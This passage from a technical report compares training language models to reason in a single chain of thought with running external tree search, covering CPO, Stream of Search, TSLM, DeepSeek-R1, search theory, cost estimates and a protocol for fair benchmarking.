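On SciQ, extra votes eventually stopped helping, perhaps because most chains shared the same mistakes. Training raised accuracy further, even though Xie and colleagues trained on other science and general-knowledge questions and none from SciQ. On MATH, voting accuracy kept rising with more samples, and even the model trained with reference solutions, at 34.7%, did not overtake it. Xie and colleagues suggest that preference training added less here because earlier fine-tuning had already fitted the starting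 model well to that kind of problem.

The comparison does not include a vote over chains sampled from the trained model. That vote might have beaten both methods on either dataset, or it might have added little if the chains were nearly identical. Without it, the SciQ result shows that training was a better use of computation than sampling, but not that sampling no longer helps.

### A theory of what search can leave behind

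*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how a model could keep the benefits of search after it stops searching. The paper represents reasoning as movement through a graph, where each point is a statement and each connection is a step from one statement to another. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, join statements into dense clusters, while hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, are rare connections between clusters.

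A chain moves around this graph at random, following the model's probabilities. Suppose that there are K clusters of about M statements each, and that the probability of taking a hard step where one is available is about ε. Only a few statements in a cluster have a way out, so the chain spends roughly 1/M of its time at one of them. It therefore needs about M/ε steps to leave a cluster. If a solution passes through a number of clusters proportional to K, the expected number of steps is about

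KM/ε,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The chain spends nearly all of this time on easy steps that lead nowhere new. Making hard steps ten times as likely would make the solution about ten times as fast.

Simply raising the probability of every unlikely step would not work, because many unlikely steps stay inside a cluster. The search has to find out which ones lead elsewhere:

1. Start several random chains from the same statement.
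2. Let them run long enough to map the cluster around it.
3. Keep running them until each reaches a statement outside the cluster, and record that last step as a hard one.
4. Repeat from new starting points until the search has covered all the clusters.

This takes about as long as solving a single problem without search. Reinforcement learning can then raise the probability of the recorded steps from ε to ε_max, which cuts the expected solution time by a factor of ε_max/ε. Because the update targets only the hard steps, it barely changes the rest of the model's behaviour.

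The search results can also train a smaller model that moves between whole clusters. It needs about K² parameters instead of (KM)², and it finds a route in a number of steps proportional to K, no matter how rare the hard steps were originally. It omits the easy steps within each cluster, so another model has to fill them in.

Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on learners that see only one path and its immediate surroundings. If a task's answer depends on the hard steps along the path, such a learner can't tell a rare step into a new cluster from a rare step within the old one. The difficulty of learning the task by gradient methods then grows exponentially with K, so a search that stays close to one path isn't enough.

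These results depend on strong assumptions:

- A chain moves quickly through each cluster and visits its statements about equally often.
- Every cluster has at least one hard step leading out, at most one hard step joins any two clusters, and all hard steps have similar probabilities.
- Problems require many hard steps on average, in proportion to the number of clusters.
- From any cluster, a chain has a reasonable chance of reaching any other before it returns.
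- For the smaller model, all hard steps into a cluster arrive at the same statement, and the ways out are easy to reach from there.

The model must also have learned the graph's probabilities almost perfectly, and each step depends only on the current statement. In the basic version, the reasoner knows the destination from the start.

Most importantly for CPO, the theory concerns speed. Every step in the graph is legitimate, so a chain may wander but never contains a false statement. When a LLaMA-2 model gives the wrong date for Poe's enlistment, the problem is accuracy, and making rare steps more likely could make it worse.

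The theory suggests that a chain should be able to replace search when a question needs a hard step that search has already found and training has preserved. Some steps are reusable more often than others. Noticing that two numbers multiply to 24 helps with many Game of 24 puzzles, whereas few questions need any one state's nickname. Search should therefore remain useful longest on questions that need a step the training searches never reached.

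### The search baseline also moves

Even if a chain has caught up with one version of search, a better or more efficient version may appear. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) reduced the computation needed for search by branching only where it seems necessary. Before expanding a state, a model judges whether the next step is routine. If so, the program continues the chain until it meets an uncertain step, then returns to ordinary tree search.

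Li tested this on 100 questions each from GSM8K and Math500, a selection of MATH problems. The table shows the results for breadth-first tree search.

| Model and dataset | Judge of when to branch | One chain | Full tree | Selective branching | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | Same model | 96% | 98% | 97% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, Math500 | Same model | 79% | 87% | 86% | 78% |
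| LLaMA-3-8B, GSM8K | Same model | 68% | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 68% | 79% | 77% | 71% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Math500 | Same model | 34% | 39% | 27% | 69% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Math500 | Qwen3-32B | 34% | 39% | 36% | 40% |

With the larger model, selective branching kept nearly all of the accuracy and ran more than four times as fast. The smaller model evaluated its own steps poorly. On Math500 it scored lower than a single chain, which suggests that it skipped branching at the steps that most needed exploration.

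Li also tried sampling several next steps and branching only when they disagreed. This also usually saved time, but in one setting it increased total time by 63% because a few questions produced very large trees.

CPO's reported 57.5-fold speed advantage is therefore specific to the search that Zhang and colleagues ran. If selective branching also cut that search's running time by 78%, the ratio would fall to about 13. A LLaMA-2 model might not judge its steps well enough to achieve that reduction, but a developer comparing CPO with search today should measure a current search method.

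The accuracy of a search also depends on its settings. In TS-LLM's experiments on Game of 24, considering more candidate steps at each state raised accuracy from 41.6% with 6 candidates to 63.3% with 20 and 74.5% with 50. A chain-of-thought model that solved 42% of the puzzles would match the search with 6 candidates but trail the one with 50 by more than 30 points.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

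The comparison should begin with equal token budgets. The count for search should include every candidate thought and every evaluator justification. For example, a four-step CPO search generates 160 thoughts and 800 verdicts, each with a justification. If a thought has 20 tokens and a justification has 40, the search uses 35,200 tokens, while a chain of four thoughts uses 80. The same budget would allow a vote over 440 chains. Since votes often stop improving well before 440 chains, it is better to report accuracy at several budgets, such as 1, 10, 50 and 400 chains.

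Token counts can still miss some computation. The totals above exclude the work of TS-LLM's evaluator, which outputs a number without generating text, so processor time is a useful second measure. Counting tokens also matters for single-pass reasoning, because some models backtrack within a single chain and may generate as much text as a small tree search.

The developer should test one chain, a vote and a search on the model both before and after training. They should choose prompts, search width and the final checkpoint on separate validation questions, and tune the search as thoroughly as the training. Recording pass@k and the number of distinct candidate thoughts would help explain any loss of search's advantage after training.

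The test should then cover tasks that training did not. New questions from the same dataset are the easiest case. A new dataset of the same kind, as SciQ was for Xie and colleagues, is harder, and a different kind of task is hardest, such as arithmetic after training only on question answering and fact verification. A developer can apply tree search to a new task by writing a new prompt, so single-pass reasoning that matches search only on its training tasks has replaced search only for those tasks.

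Finally, the test needs enough questions. Both methods should answer the same ones, and the analysis should use the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If d is the share of such questions and g is the true gap in accuracy, then an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 7.85 × d / g²

questions. The next table applies this formula to a 2-point gap, and shows the smallest gap that tests as large as CPO's could reliably detect.

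| Questions that only one method gets right | Needed for a 2-point gap | Detectable with 300 questions | Detectable with 125 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |
| 20% | 3,930 | 7.2 points | 11.2 points |
| 30% | 5,890 | 8.9 points | 13.7 points |

On a test of 4,000 questions, search might be right and the chain wrong on 440, and the chain right and search wrong on 360. Search would then lead by 2 percentage points, and a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.005.

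Failing to find a difference between chain-of-thought and search is weak evidence that they perform equally well, so a claim that the chain has caught up should come with a confidence interval. If search leads by 0.3 points on 3,930 questions and the methods disagree on 20% of them, the 95% interval runs from a 1.1-point lead for the chain to a 1.7-point lead for search. The developer could say that the chain is within 2 points of search on those tasks. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for LLaMA-2-7B, running search on that many questions would take about 80 days on one processor, and also testing search on the trained model would roughly double that.

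## Training a model to search within one chain of thought

CPO and path imitation teach a model the result of a tree search, so it writes a good path directly. A developer can instead teach the model to search, which means trying a step, rejecting it and going back, all within one long output. The model still answers in a single pass, but much of its output consists of these search steps.

### Two training texts for one puzzle

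For Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a text that teaches the result is just the three correct equations: 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. A text that teaches the process might be:

- Try 4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10, 13, 13)
- Try 13 + 13 = 26 (left: 10, 26). 26 + 10 = 36 and 26 − 10 = 16, so this fails.
- Go back to 10, 13, 13. Try 13 − 10 = 3 (left: 3, 13). 13 + 3 = 16 and 13 × 3 = 39, so this fails.
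- Go back to 4, 9, 10, 13. Try 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)
- Try 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 4, 6)
- 4 × 6 = 24, solved.

The model learns from the second text to write 4 + 9 = 13 and then recover from it. CPO uses the same step only as a dispreferred thought, so training makes the model less likely to write it. The search in the second text also leaves the first branch without trying every combination, so the model has to learn when to abandon a branch.

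A developer makes process texts by running a search and recording its moves in order, then trains the model to predict the record token by token. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the loss. The first covers every token, including the wrong steps. The second excludes the wrong steps from the loss but keeps them in the text, so the model learns to recover from a mistake without also learning to make it. The paper cites an experiment that used the first version with very small models (124 million parameters). Adding many wrong steps to the training text, each followed by a correction, raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 78% to 94%.

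### Stream of Search

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on Countdown puzzles with four starting numbers and a target between 10 and 100.

Their traces came from ordinary search programs that used 12 strategies, based on breadth-first and depth-first search with two rules of thumb. One rule measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, and the other measures how far that sum is from one of the target's factors. Each trace records the current numbers, the operation tried, any move back to an earlier state and the check against the target. It omits the rules of thumb, so the model has to infer them.

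Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 search traces, of which only 57% reached the target. They trained a second model on direct solutions to the same problems. The search model solved 51.3% of problems with new sets of numbers and the direct model solved 25.7%, although the direct model's training data contained many more correct solutions.

The search model gets far more tokens in this comparison: it can use up to 4,096 to test many combinations, while the direct model makes one short guess. Since a program can check any Countdown answer, a fairer baseline would let the direct model keep guessing until it had used as many tokens.

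Further training gave better evidence that the model had learned to search. Training the model on its own successful traces added about 5 points, and reinforcement learning that rewarded short, correct traces added about 6. The improved models also solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 original strategies had solved.

The main practical limit is the length of the search trace. In a small example from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), making 10 from 2, 3 and 5 takes two operations, but the trace contains eight. With five starting numbers, a Countdown trace can run to 60,000 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that Stream of Search kept its traces to a manageable length by using rules of thumb, which solve fewer problems than exhaustive search.

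### Marking the branches of a tree

In a single long trace, the model has to process every earlier dead end while it works on the current branch. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) introduced Tree-Structured Language Modeling, which avoids this. At each state, the model lists several next steps and puts a special marker after each one to show whether that step can be continued, has failed or has reached the goal. With 4 and 6 left, for example, it could mark 4 + 6 = 10 as a failure and 4 × 6 = 24 as the goal.

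If a step can continue, a program then copies it into its own sequence, where the model expands it. A new step depends on the path leading to it and on the siblings already listed, but not on other branches. Because those siblings are in the model's context, it is less likely than independent sampling to produce duplicates. The markers replace the separate state evaluator, but TSLM isn't strictly single-pass reasoning because an outside program handles the branches.

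The model trains on whole trees, including the failed branches. For puzzles, a program can generate the tree from the rules. Kim, Doo and Seo built trees for GSM8K by running a tree search with an instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B model and inserting the known solution, so this version needs worked solutions.

One study compared several ways of training LLaMA-3-8B. In Gridworld, one of its tasks, the model must find the shortest route across a grid described in text. The training grids measured up to 10 × 10, and the larger test grids up to 20 × 20.

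| Task | Good path only | Whole search as one text | TSLM | Reinforcement learning | Tree-of-thought, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 100% | 15.0% | 32.0% |
| Gridworld, training sizes | 78.2% | 99.7% | 100% | 24.0% | 95.0% |
| Gridworld, larger | 33.0% | 81.1% | 91.5% | 6.0% | 42.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.7% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 55.9% | 61.6% | 60.8% | 62.3% |

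The first two columns most directly compare learning the result with learning the process. Learning the process worked far better on Game of 24 and on large grids, where an early choice can lead to a dead end. It made no difference on GSM8K and did slightly worse on PrOntoQA, where the direct path was already almost always right.

The last column is more lenient, counting a question as solved if any of the first 100 finished paths is correct. On GSM8K, TSLM reached 67.2% when it could also offer several candidates. The reinforcement learning scores are a weak baseline. On Gridworld, they were far below those of simple imitation, perhaps because the model rarely found a route that earned a reward.

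TSLM can also detect puzzles that have no solution. It stopped without an answer on 97 of 100 impossible Game of 24 puzzles, while the models that wrote a single sequence almost always gave a made-up answer. Detecting them probably requires a tree small enough to search thoroughly, as it is in Game of 24.

### Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

A model can also learn to revise its work without any search traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model writes 16 solutions to each question, and a program gives each one a reward r for a correct answer in the right format. Training then weights each solution by

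A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four of the 16 solutions are correct and all follow the format, each correct one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes solutions with positive weights more likely, however they reached the answer. A solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it earns the full reward, so training can reinforce checking. If all 16 receive the same reward, the question provides no such training signal.

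DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with no example solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its steps and explored alternatives. In one example, an intermediate version stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

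The base model might have picked up these habits from internet text written by other reasoning models. To test this, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. After training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version, so text from other reasoning models can't explain the whole effect.

For smaller models, imitating a reasoning model worked better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Fine-tuning on R1's samples is also process distillation, but the model learns from a reasoning model's long chains of thought rather than the record of a search program.

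DeepSeek also tried to train with Monte Carlo tree search. It had the model divide its answers into steps, used a value model to guide the search, trained both models on the answers found, and repeated the cycle. This ran into two problems as the training grew. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position, and limiting how many the search considered sometimes trapped it among mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well, so the answering model did not keep improving with each cycle. DeepSeek cautions that its failure doesn't show the approach can't work. TS-LLM did improve in one such cycle, though on GSM8K, which is much easier.

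### Whether outside search still helps

DeepSeek concluded that MCTS can improve answers at inference when a trained value model guides it, and suggested that MCTS could complement R1's long chains. But DeepSeek reports no score for R1 with tree search, so a key score in the four-score test is missing. More recent direct comparisons of a reasoning model with and without external tree search also seem scarce.

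The closest evidence comes from majority voting, which raised R1's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% with one chain to 86.7%. At least one of 64 chains was correct on 90.0% of the problems. Computation outside the single chain therefore still helped, and voting achieved most of the gain possible from choosing perfectly among those chains. To be worth using, a tree search would have to beat that vote with the same amount of computation, or find solutions that none of the 64 chains reached.

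More search doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K with an AlphaZero-style search levelled off and then fell as the token budget grew, and the results on Game of 24 were similar. With ReSCALE, a new method, accuracy on GSM8K kept rising as the budget grew. ReSCALE samples candidates differently and repeatedly drops the weaker half, so more of the budget goes to the stronger ones.

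Longer search within the chain of thought can also help. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed search trees from what models wrote while playing a game. Models with larger trees tended to win more often. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more at its high reasoning setting than at medium. The paper treats this as evidence that search caused the improvement, since the model's weights were the same at both settings. However, the higher setting may also have increased checking and other kinds of reasoning. The word "myopic" in the title suggests that the planning was still short-sighted.

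### Is search a separate capability?

Xiang and colleagues argue that written solutions usually omit most of the work that produced them. One example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution is a few sentences long and requires no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. The first step makes little sense until the reader knows how the proof ends. A model trained only on finished solutions gets no examples of the failed attempts that lead to such an idea.

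They call this missing exploration Meta Chain-of-Thought. To teach it, they propose training a model on written-out searches, followed by reinforcement learning.

Xiang and colleagues favour the view that search gives a model a capability that more training could also supply, rather than a separate one. They suggest that accuracy depends on model size, training and computation at inference, and that more of one can make up for less of another. In board games, for example, a better-trained network needs less search to play equally well.

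Their own experiment shows that this exchange has limits. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 model on mathematics, which raised its single-answer accuracy on MATH from about 20% to 40%. After 15% of the training, a vote over 64 answers already beat that final score. When training ended, at least one of 64 attempts was correct on nearly 85% of the problems. They acknowledge that the gap might disappear with larger models and more training, as it seems to have done for advanced models on GSM8K.

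The strongest objection to replacing search with training comes from harder problems. Xiang and colleagues cite work in which some models wrote only the route through a maze, while others wrote out a search first. On small mazes, the models that wrote only the route did about as well as smaller models that searched, but they fell behind as the mazes grew. The length of a route grows roughly in proportion to the size of the maze, while the search needed to find it can grow exponentially. Training can teach a model to search, but on such problems the model has to write out a search that is too long to fit in the short chains CPO trains.

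A model can learn the form of search without becoming much more accurate. Xiang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model to write up to eight solutions in a row until it reached one that it treated as correct. It learned to make more attempts at harder problems, averaging 2.5 on the easiest level of MATH and 5.8 on the hardest, but the best run improved accuracy by only 2%. They blame too little data and a mismatch between the new training and the model's earlier reinforcement learning.

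### Why finding the first mistake matters

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a theory of when repeated attempts in one chain should beat independent ones. In their account, the model writes a full attempt, looks for the step where it went wrong, and becomes less likely to repeat it. Failed attempts stay in the text.

Suppose a problem has 20 steps with two options each, only one sequence is correct, and the model chooses at random. Independent chains need 2²⁰, or about a million, attempts on average. Now suppose the model always finds its earliest mistake and never repeats it. Each failure then rules out one of the 20 wrong options along the correct path, so the model succeeds by its 21st attempt.

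The theorem allows for a less reliable model. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring some logarithmic factors, the number of attempts is at most of the order of

nWm + (nW / qη) log(1/γ) + (1/q²) log(1/δ)

- **n** is the number of steps, and **W** is the largest number of options at each step.
- **q** is the minimum chance of finding the earliest mistake once it has occurred in **m** failed attempts.
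- **η** is how strongly the model turns away from a step each time it marks it as wrong.
- **γ** is the lowest probability that the model gives to taking a correct next step.

The bound grows polynomially with n, whereas the number of independent attempts needed can grow exponentially. The bound also grows slowly as the right step becomes less likely. If that step has a probability of 1 in 1,000, independent sampling needs about 1,000 tries to produce it, but log(1/γ) is only about 7.

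The advantage disappears if the model detects its mistakes too late. Suppose it attributes failures only to steps in the second half of a 20-step attempt until it has ruled out all of those steps. Wolf and colleagues prove that its chance of taking the right first step stays the same for more than 1,000 attempts. Each wrong start has so many continuations that ruling them out one at a time makes little progress. If the model always finds its mistake within a fixed number of steps, the computation required grows exponentially with that number.

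The theory also gives some support to training on process texts. A model that imitates an efficient search closely enough matches that search's success rate, and the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with n and W. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the best policy avoids suspect steps in the way the theory assumes. If the model identifies its first mistake correctly 80% of the time, then each time it marks a step as that mistake, the odds of taking that step should fall by a factor of four.

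However, the theory assumes that the model gives every necessary step some probability and never resumes from a step it has already marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues found that real models do resume from such steps, and that the resulting loops explain many of their failures.

The theory's predictions were tested on AIME 2025 with two small models distilled from R1. Each chain was cut about every 1,000 tokens to estimate how often the model would reach the right answer from that point. This success rate generally rose, with some reversals, in chains that ended correctly, but stayed low and fluctuated in chains that failed. Most self-corrections changed the success rate only slightly, some reduced it, and a few raised it greatly.

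These results fit the theory but don't test its main claim about the number of attempts. A chain that ends correctly must have a high success rate near the end, so part of the pattern is unavoidable. Error-finding was tested separately, by inserting one mistake into arithmetic and equation-solving chains. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model often found the exact step containing the mistake, but an inserted mistake may be easier to spot than a model's own flawed idea.

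### What a long chain costs

Training a model to search within its chain of thought achieves only part of the saving that CPO seeks. On 366 competition mathematics problems, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens before answering. It used fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Wei and colleagues suggest a rough formula for comparing such costs:

computation ≈ 2 × P × T + 2 × Pₑ × Tₑ + cost of checking

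P and T are the parameter and token counts for the model that writes the reasoning, and Pₑ and Tₑ are the same counts for the evaluator. The table applies the formula to a 7-billion-parameter model with no outside checker.

| Output | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the short chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chain of four thoughts | 80 | 1.1 trillion | 1 |
| Chain as long as R1's average | 8,793 | 123 trillion | 110 |
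| Four-step CPO search | 35,200 | 493 trillion | 440 |

The ratios are only illustrative, because the long chains came from much harder questions and the other two rows use the thought lengths assumed earlier. The formula also ignores the compute needed to process the text already written, which grows as a chain gets longer, so it underestimates the compute that long chains use.

A long chain can also take longer than a tree search that uses more tokens, because the model has to write the chain's tokens in order, while a tree search can expand many branches at once. At 50 tokens per second, a chain of 8,793 tokens takes nearly three minutes.

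The extra text can still be worthwhile. On the same competition problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, while R1 solved 61.8%. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 and was barely more accurate than a single GPT-4o answer. But R1 and GPT-4o are different models with different training, so the comparison can't show how much of R1's lead comes from revising its work.

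Making process texts can be expensive too. Xiang and colleagues estimated the value of each state from 128 completions, and a single MCTS tree took up to 20 million tokens, or about $100, so searching 200 questions would cost up to $20,000. A puzzle solver can produce traces without a language model. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also avoids building trees, but it requires a great deal of training computation.

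### Matching the approach to the task

The first consideration is how many dead ends the problem has. If a question takes only a few steps and the model usually chooses well, training it on the result of the search preserves most of the saving. Wei and colleagues warn that large inference budgets bring little benefit on short or easy problems. If a plausible first step often leads nowhere, the model needs a way to backtrack. It then matters whether the model can recognise its own errors early enough to act on them.

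| Task | Approach to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps and few dead ends | Result distillation, such as CPO | A short chain is usually enough |
| Many dead ends, with rules that a program can follow | Stream of Search or TSLM | A solver can produce cheap, accurate traces |
| Checkable answers but no solver, with a capable base model | Reinforcement learning | It needs answers but no search traces |
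| Checkable answers and a small model | Imitation of a stronger reasoning model's chains | In DeepSeek's test, this beat direct reinforcement learning |
| Errors that the model notices late or not at all, but a program can detect | Outside tree search with that program | The model's own revisions may not reach the first mistake |
| A strict limit on waiting time | CPO, or parallel search if there is enough hardware | A long chain has to generate its tokens in order |
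| Facts that the model can't recall | Access to documents | Backtracking can't supply missing knowledge |
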